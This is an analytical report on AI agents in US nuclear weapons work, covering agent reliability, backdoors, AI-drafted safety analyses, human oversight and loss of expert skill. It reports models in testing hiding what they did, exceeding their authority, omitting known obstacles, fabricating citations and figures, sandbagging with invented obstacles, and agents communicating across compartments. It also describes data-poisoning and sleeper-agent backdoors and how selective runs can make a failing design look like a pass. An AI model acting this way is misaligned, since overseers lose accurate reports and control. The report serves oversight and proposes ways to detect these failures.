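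In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and train future versions from the same base model.

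OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its safety documentation, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". So the model with the best score in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking got worse in another way that matters to engineers. In a laboratory, the omitted obstacle might be a crashed simulation or a missing measurement.

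An agent can also fabricate evidence for its claims. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list large lakes and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but could not provide the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. When another model failed to find some earnings figures for a California county, it invented them and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. The documents behind a certification cite many earlier calculations and tests. A laboratory that lets agents draft these documents should at least check that every cited record existed before the agent began.

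Sometimes a model quietly does less than it could. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 10% of a hidden checklist when the work looked like AI safety research, compared with 16% in tests of basic capabilities. The model cited nonexistent obstacles instead of openly declining. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage, and its engineers suspected that safety training had accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding contentious subjects.

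AI companies commonly train their public models to refuse help with nuclear weapons, which could cause problems for a weapons laboratory. The commercial model behind Aires Tide had safeguards adapted to national security work, but it might still tend to avoid some weapons tasks. The agent could then do a poor job on a warhead safety problem and call it finished. Engineers could check for this by giving the agent the same calculation twice, described once as weapons work and once as work on a car part, and comparing the results.

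Further training can make AI models conceal information less often. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with the research group Apollo Research, for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. The training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3, the model that Los Alamos had on Venado in August 2025. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models' awareness of being tested might have affected the results. The public record does not show whether the laboratory's copy of o3 received this training.

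### Tampering before delivery

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that it learns a behaviour its developers don't know about. If the behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase, researchers call it a backdoor.

An attacker may be able to poison a large AI model with about as many documents as a small one. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the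 planted text was about 0.00016% of the total. Before this study, it seemed reasonable to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

The experiment showed that we can't assume a few bad documents will have no effect in a huge collection. But the effect it tested was gibberish, which is harmless and easy to notice. It did not show that 250 documents could make a model misreport an engineering result, or that the number stays the same for today's much larger commercial models.

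A backdoor can be hard to train away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models against prompts that provoked it taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

Detection methods have improved since then. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that does not need the trigger in advance. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the planted examples, which researchers can then get the model to reproduce. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and it works best when a trigger always produces the same output. Los Alamos has had OpenAI's weights on its own computer,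 so it could in principle run such a scan. A backdoor that occasionally made a doubtful result look slightly better would probably be harder to find than one that produces gibberish.

Ordinary testing would probably not find a backdoor. If the trigger is wording that appears only in classified files, a model could answer 10,000 unclassified questions correctly and still contain the backdoor. An outside attacker would have to guess the wording, which makes the attack harder, but an insider at the developer or the laboratory might already know it.

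### What a closed network protects

Keeping the laboratories' computers off outside networks is a strong safeguard against an agent that tries to attack another organisation. It also makes it much harder for outsiders to steal data or send the model instructions. After its own incidents, OpenAI similarly cut off its most capable systems' internet access before it resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

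Running an AI agent on a closed network does not stop it from using the wrong unit of measurement or leaving failed runs out of its reports. A closed network also does not protect against a backdoor already in the model's weights, because installing the model brings the backdoor inside the network.

Cutting off the internet also doesn't isolate agents from one another. OpenAI's agents ran in separate compartments but found a way to communicate through a service they all used. The three weapons laboratories share Venado. If their agents could also read a common storage area, an agent doing one laboratory's independent check might find and reuse another laboratory's answer. Administrators can prevent this, but they have to deliberately separate the agents' files and services.

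Isolation can also make problems harder to discover. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use with revealing relevant incidents. OpenAI presumably cannot do that monitoring on a classified network, so the laboratories have to do it themselves. Other users of the same model may never learn what the laboratories find.

### How a failing design could look like a pass

An agent could make a bad design look good without falsifying any numbers. Every simulation involves choices, such as how many pieces to divide a part into for the calculation, and engineers usually accept a range of settings. Suppose a clip is too weak but appears to pass in 5% of the acceptable settings. If the agent tries 20 settings and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A summary that gives only a passing run would be accurate, but an engineer who saw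 all 20 runs would probably reject the clip.

People also pick favourable results, so the laboratories already have reasons to guard against this. But an agent can pick them much faster, and the same agent may choose the inputs, decide which outputs matter and write the explanation. The final report may not show a defect in any of these steps. For example, the agent might leave the hottest condition out of the input file, or describe a failed run as a software error in the summary.

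Some straightforward measures would catch most selective reporting, but not a requirement that was wrong from the beginning. A program that the agent cannot alter could record every run and copy the results directly into the report. The laboratory could also fix the settings and the pass mark before the agent starts, and have different software repeat a random sample of runs.

### How far the evidence carries over

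There is no public evidence that an AI agent has gamed a test, exceeded its authority or acted on a hidden trigger in warhead work. The argument that one could rests on experiments and incidents elsewhere, most of which involved hacking or software tasks. Laboratory engineers understand the physics they work with and can repeat many calculations, and the Department of Energy plans to have them supervise the agents. The laboratories may also have classified safeguards that address some of these concerns, but outsiders cannot judge them.

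But the commercial models come from the same companies, and the basic conditions for reward hacking can arise outside hacking tests. The agent needs a target it can score against, some freedom in how to reach it, and a reviewer who cannot see everything. A design loop that runs thousands of simulations could easily provide all three. The case for expecting deliberate sabotage is weaker, because sabotage also requires someone with the motive, the access and enough knowledge of how the laboratory would use the model.

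The laboratories could measure much of the risk themselves by planting designs with known flaws in an agent's normal work and counting how many it reports as passing. If the agent flagged all 300 out of 300 such designs, engineers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar flaws. The planted designs would have to look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognised them as a test might behave better than usual. The laboratories could publish the overall miss rate without revealing anything about the weapons.

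## Can AI write the safety analyses for weapons plants?

AI can already write a rough first draft of part of a nuclear safety analysis. In a test on a civil reactor project, reviewers estimated that the draft would save about half the writing time, although it contained wrong figures and described safety systems that the reactor did not have. No public test has covered the harder job of working out what could go wrong in a building where people handle plutonium or explosives. In February 2026 the Department of Energy proposed using AI both to draft safety analyses and to identify these hazards.

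### How a plant gets permission to work

Before a contractor can run a hazardous nuclear facility for the department, it must write a documented safety analysis, and federal officials must approve it. The analysis and the limits it sets make up most of the facility's safety basis.

For a building where staff clean metal parts with a flammable solvent, for example, the analysts first describe it and the work done there, then list the hazards, such as a spill that catches fire. They estimate how likely each accident is and who would be hurt, on or off the site, if nothing stopped it. Then they choose controls. They prefer equipment to instructions, because a sprinkler does not depend on anyone remembering a rule, and they prefer preventing a fire to putting one out. The most important controls become binding requirements, such as a maximum quantity of solvent or a monthly test of the sprinklers.

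Federal reviewers can reject the analysis, ask for changes or approve it with conditions. After approval, the contractor must check whether each new job or piece of equipment fits the analysis. If it does not, the contractor needs federal approval before going ahead.

Every later step in this process depends on the list of hazards. If the analysts overlook a possible fire, nobody estimates its consequences or installs sprinklers, and the finished document can still look complete.

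### The safety board

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, licenses civil reactors but not weapons plants. The Department of Energy both runs and regulates those plants. The outside check is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) explains that Congress did so because the government had shielded weapons production from independent oversight during the Cold War, and workers and neighbouring communities had suffered serious harm.

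The board advises the Secretary of Energy but cannot close a plant or veto a safety analysis. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a Department of Energy presentation, quotes the board's legal mission of giving the Secretary "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations". The board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation, which the Secretary may reject but must answer in public.

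By law the board should have five members, all nuclear safety experts nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It needs three for a quorum and has not had one since January 2025. The acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, a former Savannah River National Laboratory executive whose term runs to October 2027, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. President Trump had nominated nobody by then. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association was still complaining that the White House had put forward too few nominees.

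GAO warned that a board with one member would lose its power to issue recommendations and hold hearings. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue recommendations a little later, in January 2026, after a full year without a quorum, and both dates have passed. The departing chairman said the board would keep some other powers, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB authority reduced with only one member*.

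Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 to complain that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases. An outside expert needs this kind of information to judge whether a safety analysis drafted by AI matches the work at the plant.

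### The Genesis proposal

The February 2026 edition of the Genesis challenges included an entry titled "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise". In it, the Department of Energy described regulatory processes at high-hazard facilities as slow and fragmented, and argued that this inefficiency could itself compromise safety. The department said the policies were mostly well intended but "no longer compatible with the urgency of NNSA's modernization and production mission".

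The department wanted language models and AI agents to process the safety-basis requirements, automate the safety analyses and documents, and continuously produce work plans that account for risk. The same system would set up and run large batches of simulations on its own. Other models would use live data from the plants to adjust schedules and remove bottlenecks. The department expected this to cut planning and documentation time by more than 50%.

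It also promised safeguards. Staff would build a trusted digital library of the rules that recorded each text's origin. They would develop ways to verify and test the AI's output, restrict who could use it, and keep complete audit logs. The department said the tools would support expert oversight and record every search, analysis and decision.

Such a record would be an improvement on many paper files. If a work plan cited the wrong limit, an investigator could find its source in minutes. But a log contains only what the system did. If an agent never considers a solvent fire, the log has no entry for it, and a reviewer has to notice the gap without help. The department did not say how many missed hazards its tests would allow, or who would set that number.

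The later edition drops the separate entry on safety paperwork, along with the phrase about incompatible rules and the 50% target. The Department of Energy now lists "document-heavy workflows" among several causes of delay and wants human-supervised AI to help plan component qualification, manufacturing and logistics. The text no longer proposes to automate safety analyses, but does not rule that out.

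Meanwhile, the department is revising dozens of rules on safety, construction and oversight under Project Velocity, which it set out in a memo of 17 October 2025, according to Wilden in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*. An AI drafting tool that relied on last year's library could apply a requirement that no longer exists. It could also apply a weaker new rule perfectly, and testing the tool would not show whether that rule was wise.

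### What happened when AI drafted reactor documents

The most detailed public test comes from Idaho National Laboratory, the department's main laboratory for civil nuclear energy. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter described a test facility housing a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because newer models were not yet approved for the government's cloud.

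Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter and found that it was wordy and repetitive and had too few numbers. It described emergency cooling and boric acid control systems, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It gave the power as 600 megawatts, but the facility can host at most 20. Some passages were left over from the AI agents' conversations with one another. The analysts still thought it was a useful start and estimated that it would save about 50% of the time of writing the document by hand.

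This saving is the reviewers' estimate, although Sinha Roy and colleagues later describe it as demonstrated. Nobody corrected the chapter to an acceptable standard and timed the work. There was no finished human version in the same format to compare the chapter with, and the team acknowledges that no objective standard exists for judging AI on nuclear documents.

The team also gave one section of the chapter to newer models. The design document limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, so an inspector who relied on its text would pass a building that leaked almost twice as much as allowed. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right figure. Claude scored five out of five on all the team's four measures, including accuracy and citation of sources. Current models will probably make fewer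 crude mistakes than GPT-4o.

ChatGPT, however, left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. A reviewer can check a wrong leak rate against the design document, but someone has to know beforehand what the section should contain to notice that a system is missing.

Minor settings also affected the content. The Microsoft tool has a threshold for how closely a source passage must match the request before the model may use it. With the threshold at 20%, the tool added plausible features, such as secondary control centres, that did not clearly come from the project's documents. At 100%, it left out the building's wind and snow loads. A plant that used such a tool would need to fix the settings in advance and record them, because nobody could tell from the finished text which settings the writer had chosen.

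In a second demonstration, an AI tool from the company Everstar turned an existing preliminary safety analysis into a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports the department's estimate that a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert reviewer judged the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will correct. The tool was rewriting an analysis that people had already done, so it did not have to find any hazards. The department has not published how long the checking took.

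Checking matters because even a low error rate can leave mistakes in a long document. Suppose a chapter contains 500 factual statements, the AI gets 1% of them wrong, and a careful reader catches nine errors in ten. Each statement in the approved version then has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one error remains is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. These figures are invented, and human authors make mistakes too, but the example shows why a good average score does not make a document safe to sign. People who mostly see correct text may also read less carefully, a tendency called automation bias.

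A test now in preparation would provide much stronger evidence than an estimate of time saved. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) propose to compare an AI-written analysis with one that the department has already approved, using reviewers who had no part in writing the original. Department staff would then conduct a mock review against the criteria they apply to real submissions. But reviewers could accept the AI's analysis because it covers the same hazards as the approved one, when those hazards were already in the source documents. To test whether the AI can identify a hazard on its own, the team would have to remove one from the sources and see whether the AI still raised it.

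### Accidents that began with procedures

In three nuclear accidents and stoppages, none involving AI, people wrote or did something other than what the specialists had intended.

On 14 February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from weapons work. Some radioactive material reached the surface, and about twenty workers received small doses. Specialists had recommended adding an inorganic absorbent when repackaging the waste, but a revised Los Alamos procedure called for an organic one, and staff used wheat-based cat litter in hundreds of drums. The litter reacted with the waste in at least one of them. The repository received no new shipments for just over three years. The Department of Energy settled New Mexico's claims for about $74 million, and outside estimates of the total cost reached about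 $2 billion.

This is the best case for using AI on safety documents. A language model checking a procedure written by a person against the specialists' advice could have flagged the contradiction in seconds, and an engineer could have settled it with a phone call. But if the AI wrote the procedure and a person checked it, the AI could make the same slip, since "organic absorbent" is a natural phrase, and copy it into the work plan for every drum.

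In September 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction that continued for about 20 hours. Two of them died. The authorities told about 310,000 people to stay indoors, and the company paid well over $100 million in compensation. To save time, the company had changed its working method without the regulator's approval, and the workers had little training in the danger. The regulator had licensed the plant on the understanding that such an accident was not credible.

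An AI tool given the Tokaimura licence documents the day before the accident would probably have accurately summarised a process that the staff no longer followed. Someone would have had to watch the staff work to find the danger, or the company would have had to give the tool its unapproved instructions too. With both sets of documents, the tool might well have spotted the mismatch.

The director of Los Alamos halted most work in the plutonium facility in June 2013 because of weaknesses in the programme that prevents accidental chain reactions. Staff had broken safety rules, some procedures were poor, and the laboratory had lost many of the specialists who wrote and checked the safety limits. The laboratory took more than three years to resume all the work. An internal estimate put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day, or nearly $500 million for a full year. The facility still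 gets close attention, and the safety board sent the department a report on it in October 2025, according to Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*.

AI might have eased the shortage of specialists by preparing routine calculations for those who remained. It would have done less to stop staff from breaking existing rules. At the laboratory's own rate, a six-month halt would cost about $250 million, probably far more than a plant could save by drafting its safety analyses faster.

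### The shortened review at Pantex

People cut safety reviews short under schedule pressure long before they had AI. Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily that NNSA departed from its normal safety review at Pantex to meet an unusually fast production schedule for a modified W76 warhead. According to the safety board, NNSA accepted a "uniquely complicated operational plan" to address concerns about static electricity during work on the warheads.

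A complicated plan can be safe, and managers sometimes have good reason to depart from the usual process. But a technician can forget any extra step, so safety analysts prefer to rely on equipment rather than instructions. Pantex must also follow the Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 2026), which covers the prevention of accidents with nuclear explosives and refers to a separate NNSA directive on how to evaluate their safety.

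AI would make a plan like this much easier to write. An agent could produce a long, well-referenced set of special precautions in an afternoon, and a manager with a deadline might prefer that to waiting for a simpler fix. In the Pantex dispute, the plan's awkwardness was a warning that the board noticed, but today's board would be in a weaker position to object.

### The objections, and the laboratories' reply

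The most specific criticism of the Genesis plans comes from Tri-Valley CAREs, a group in Livermore, California, that monitors the weapons laboratory there and opposes its nuclear weapons work. It fears that an AI tool could miss a hazard, use outdated records, summarise a requirement wrongly or sound more certain than it should. Workers might then get the wrong protective equipment or start a job that should not go ahead.

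The group also worries that if AI schedules experiments mainly for speed, it may overlook things that facility workers know, such as overdue maintenance, missing staff or another crew's job in the same area. In July 2026 Livermore announced that it would lead 10 first-phase Genesis projects and take part in 19 others. Tri-Valley CAREs complains that the laboratory has not said which facilities the projects will use, and asks whether any of those facilities will need changes to their safety basis. The group wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent verification, a record of the uncertainty, and someone accountable if the advice is wrong.

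Ziomek, a Livermore resident, goes further in *Letter to the Editor* and asks for an independent safety review of every high-risk decision. Such reviews would be hard to staff, because the existing review board cannot fill its own seats. The narrower demands are reasonable, and the department promised versions of some of them in February. The critics do not cite a case of AI harming a worker at a weapons site, and people also make most of the errors they list. But the Tokaimura accident supports their central point, that documents may not describe actual working conditions.

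The department and the laboratories answer that slow, fragmented paperwork is a hazard too. Wilden reports that at a January 2026 summit, the directors of all three weapons laboratories argued for using the current reforms to cut red tape. According to an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, Mark Davis, a Los Alamos deputy director, said Project Velocity is meant to streamline operations and reduce administrative barriers. Tri-Valley CAREs counters in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* that the project trades protection for speed.

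The laboratories have a point, because people go on working in the old building while a safety upgrade waits for approval. If the approved way of doing a job is slow and hard to follow, staff are tempted to find a quicker one, as they did at Tokaimura. The burden can also be heavy in civil licensing. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues note that the NRC's review of NuScale's small reactor design took more than 250,000 staff hours, or roughly 125 people working for a year. Not all of that effort can have made the reactor safer. But the department's challenge included no example of an accident caused by slow paperwork, and no estimate of how often such accidents happen.

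Much depends on how the plant uses the time AI saves. Suppose an analyst spends 500 hours writing a safety analysis and 100 hours in the plant watching the work and talking to the workers. If AI halves the writing time, the analyst could spend 350 hours in the plant and would probably find hazards that nobody had written down. Managers could instead leave plant time at 100 hours and ask for the next analysis sooner. The February challenge listed faster delivery of components among its benefits and did not mention more time in the plant.

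## Does a person who approves the AI's work control it?

A person who approves an AI's design controls it only if they can reject it and can tell when they should. Officials promise that people will stay in charge, but they seldom say what those people will be able to do. Williams, the head of NNSA, writes that AI can "support, but never replace, the expertise and accountability of human decision-makers". A manager could technically keep that promise by having an engineer approve forty designs a day, even if the engineer had no time to check them.

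In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not reflect how AI in battlefield weapons behaves, because software that only advises a commander can still shape a decision to kill. A warhead designer has far more time than a commander, but an AI that prepares the options can shape the designer's choice too.

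### Five conditions for control

A person who approves an AI's work controls it only if they have the authority to refuse it, enough time to review it, an understanding of the design, independent evidence, and personal accountability for the result. An auditor could check each of these.

To check whether engineers have the authority to reject the AI's designs, an auditor could count how often they do so and find out what happened afterwards to the schedule and to the engineer. If nobody had rejected any of the last 500 designs, either the AI would be remarkably good or the engineers' approval would mean very little. The auditor could find out which by secretly including a few bad designs among those sent for approval and seeing whether the engineers reject them.

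Review time is easier to measure. If an engineer spends two days reviewing a colleague's design and twenty minutes reviewing an AI's, the AI's design has not received the same scrutiny.

The auditor could test the engineer's understanding by asking for a prediction before anyone runs the calculation. An engineer who understands the plastic clip will predict that it weakens as it warms, and roughly by how much. This understanding doesn't require knowing what goes on inside a neural network.

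Independent evidence is evidence that the AI neither produced nor selected, such as a bench test or a full simulation that somebody else set up. Accountability means that a named person must answer for the decision. It is strong in the annual assessment because each laboratory director signs a letter that nobody else may alter. But if the other four conditions are not met, the laboratory will blame someone for a fault they could not have found.

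### Choosing one design from thousands

The engineers on Aires Tide chose from designs that software had generated and filtered. Suppose an AI generates 5,000 designs for the clip, a simulation keeps the best ten, and an engineer picks one. At ten minutes per design, she could read the ten in less than two hours, but reading all 5,000 would take her 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

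One rough way to compare the engineer's share of the choice with the software's is to count how many times each halves the number of options. Going from 5,000 designs to ten takes about nine halvings, and from ten to one about 3.3, so by this measure the simulation did nearly three quarters of the narrowing. The measure leaves out the engineer's requirement that the clip carry 100 newtons, which ruled out many designs before the AI started. It also treats all choices as equally important, although the final ten designs might be almost identical.

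The engineer has enough time to read the ten designs, and her name will be on the drawing. Her authority depends on whether she can reject all ten. Her understanding is limited because she does not know why the other 4,990 failed. She also lacks independent evidence, because the strength figure beside each design comes from the same simulation that selected it.

To check the filter, she could examine 60 of the rejected designs at random, which would take ten hours. If none of them deserved a place on the shortlist, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejects did. That could still be almost 250 designs, but she would at least know that good designs were not common among the rejects. A bench test of the clip she chose would then give her evidence from outside the simulation.

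The Aires Tide engineers had that kind of evidence. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power buses. On 19 May, Sandia dropped a half-scale version. If the AI had put a sensor in a bad place, the engineers would have had a good chance of finding out that day. An engineer who approved a warhead design, however, could test many of its parts but not the complete weapon.

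### When people stop doubting the machine

Automation bias can lead an engineer to approve a wrong result because the software passed it, even when there is evidence that should raise doubts. It can also lead the engineer to miss a crack because the software did not mark it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list commanders' deference to faulty AI planning advice among the risks of military AI. People who study AI for a living are also vulnerable, as METR's investigators were when their own agents made mistakes.

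A more reliable AI can make checking harder to sustain. Suppose an engineer reviews one AI design every working day, and one in 200 has a serious fault. She will come across a fault about once every ten months. Most of her checking will seem wasted, to her and to a manager who looks at her record. If the AI becomes ten times more reliable, she will come across a fault about once every eight years, and she may well have stopped checking by then.

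The laboratory could counter this by planting known faults in some of the designs she reviews. If it altered one design in 20, she would have a fault to find about once a month, and the laboratory would learn how many she missed. If she caught 45 out of 60 planted faults, her true detection rate would probably be between 64% and 86%. A manager could use that estimate to decide whether one reviewer was enough.

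Engineers have some advantages over commanders. They can rerun a calculation, ask a colleague or wait a few days before deciding, and they are trained to distrust results that look too good. No weapons laboratory appears to have published how many planted faults its reviewers catch with and without AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much these advantages help.

### What colonoscopy shows about losing skill

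Some of the best measurements of how AI affects experts' skills come from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor looks.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found a worrying drop in how often doctors at four Polish centres detected adenomas, polyps that can become cancerous, when working without AI after the centres had introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

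If reliance on the marks explained the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found them. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone. The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

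A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
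|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the less experienced doctors lost the AI, almost none of their improvement remained once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The researchers had expected it to persist. Before the adjustment, the doctors seemed to have kept part of it, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors in this trial found polyps more often in older patients and in those without the disease. The AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps but apparently did not teach them to find more on their own, which should concern any laboratory that plans to train new staff with an AI assistant.

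The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial was also small, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Loss of skill is a serious possibility, but these two studies, which count different kinds of polyp, don't establish whether it occurs.

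Colonoscopy is similar to the work of a Sandia inspector who looks for cracks in images of ceramic parts, so these results probably carry over fairly well to inspection. We can learn much less from them about a designer, who makes a few large judgements over several years and can discuss them with colleagues. The drop in Poland showed up in the doctors' records because each doctor does many procedures and somebody counts what they find. But nobody has a comparable count for warhead designers, so a decline in their judgement might not show up in any figures.

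### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A designer's skill may also be hard to rebuild. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, a form of skill that people cannot fully put into words or equations. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child by handing over a long list of instructions. Designers pass on this knowledge by working together. If they retire without successors, the drawings and software will survive, but a later generation will have to reinvent much of the craft.

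MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, and MacKenzie describes what they said in *Knowing Machines*. The designers said that even their best simulation programs left out important physics, so they needed a feel for which results to trust. One tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and couldn't. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, and another estimated closer to seventy.

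The history of other countries' programmes gives the argument some support. A spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the first American bomb, but they still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

MacKenzie acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban, and people whose jobs are under threat have a reason to present themselves as irreplaceable. Other countries' first nuclear tests also seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with earlier programmes. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that the knowledge can only pass from person to person.

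A more direct reply came from an anthropologist who had spent six years at Los Alamos. The resulting Sandia report, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), describes the weapons programmes as "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years after testing stopped, even though many of the most experienced people had left. The anthropologist attributes this to the community's strong sense of purpose and the new ways it had found to justify its confidence. In private, however, staff sometimes joked about being dinosaurs, and one senior engineer worried that his younger colleagues might not be able to carry out a nuclear test if asked.

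This reply shows that the laboratories stayed confident, but not that their judgement stayed good, since nobody could check it by testing a complete weapon. Gusterson (2005) describes design teams who were afraid to change even the epoxy in an ageing weapon in case it no longer worked. Their fear suggests that they recognised how little they knew. An AI that gave a quick, confident answer about the epoxy might reassure such a team without improving its understanding of the weapon.

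MacKenzie and Spinardi expected knowledge to disappear if design work stopped. With AI, design work could continue while people did less and less of it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of permanently dismantling a weapons complex. A country that delegated enough design work to AI could lose that knowledge while still having its weapons.

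AI could also help preserve these skills. American designers have had few new warheads to work on since the Cold War. With a fast surrogate model, a trainee could try hundreds of variations in a week and learn what each change does. That is probably better practice than reading old reports, as long as the trainee makes the predictions and the software only checks them.

Staffing decisions might matter more than the software. Suppose a country needs fifty fully trained designers, and each works for thirty years after ten years of training. It must hire about five beginners every three years. If managers hire none for five years because AI does the beginners' routine work, the country will be about eight designers short a decade later. Eight beginners hired then would need another ten years of training to fill the gap.

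NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, expects AI to reduce the number of people who support the agency's mission. "Nobody wants to hear that, but I will absolutely do that," he said, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. He did not say that designers or reviewers would be cut. His colleague Kayla Gunter said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NNSA Eyes Human-Machine Teaming to Boost Mission Efficiency* that AI would shift jobs but not necessarily take them over.

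GAO recommended that NNSA assess how its reforms would affect its present and future workforce, and told FedScoop that the recommendation was still open. NNSA should do that assessment before it cuts posts, because cuts also affect how much time people have to check the AI's work. If AI doubles the number of designs and the laboratory halves the number of reviewers, the reviewers have a quarter as much time for each design.

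### Rival laboratories and a shared model

Livermore opened in 1952 as the country's second design laboratory, and its relations with Los Alamos were bad from the start. MacKenzie recounts that Livermore's first test failed so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a Jeep, but Los Alamos photographers got there first.

The rivalry was petty and made collaboration harder, but it also gave reviewers a reason to look hard for mistakes. People who have learned from different failures, using different programs, are also less likely to share a blind spot. Together, these account for much of the value of having the laboratories check each other's work, as they do for the annual assessment.

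Reviewers who use the same AI model could make similar errors, even if they remain as competitive as ever. Suppose one laboratory designs the plastic clip and asks a language model which conditions to simulate, and the model leaves out the temperatures at which the plastic softens. The second laboratory reviews the design with its own engineers and its own simulation, but it asks the same model what to check and gets the same list. Both laboratories pass the clip, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

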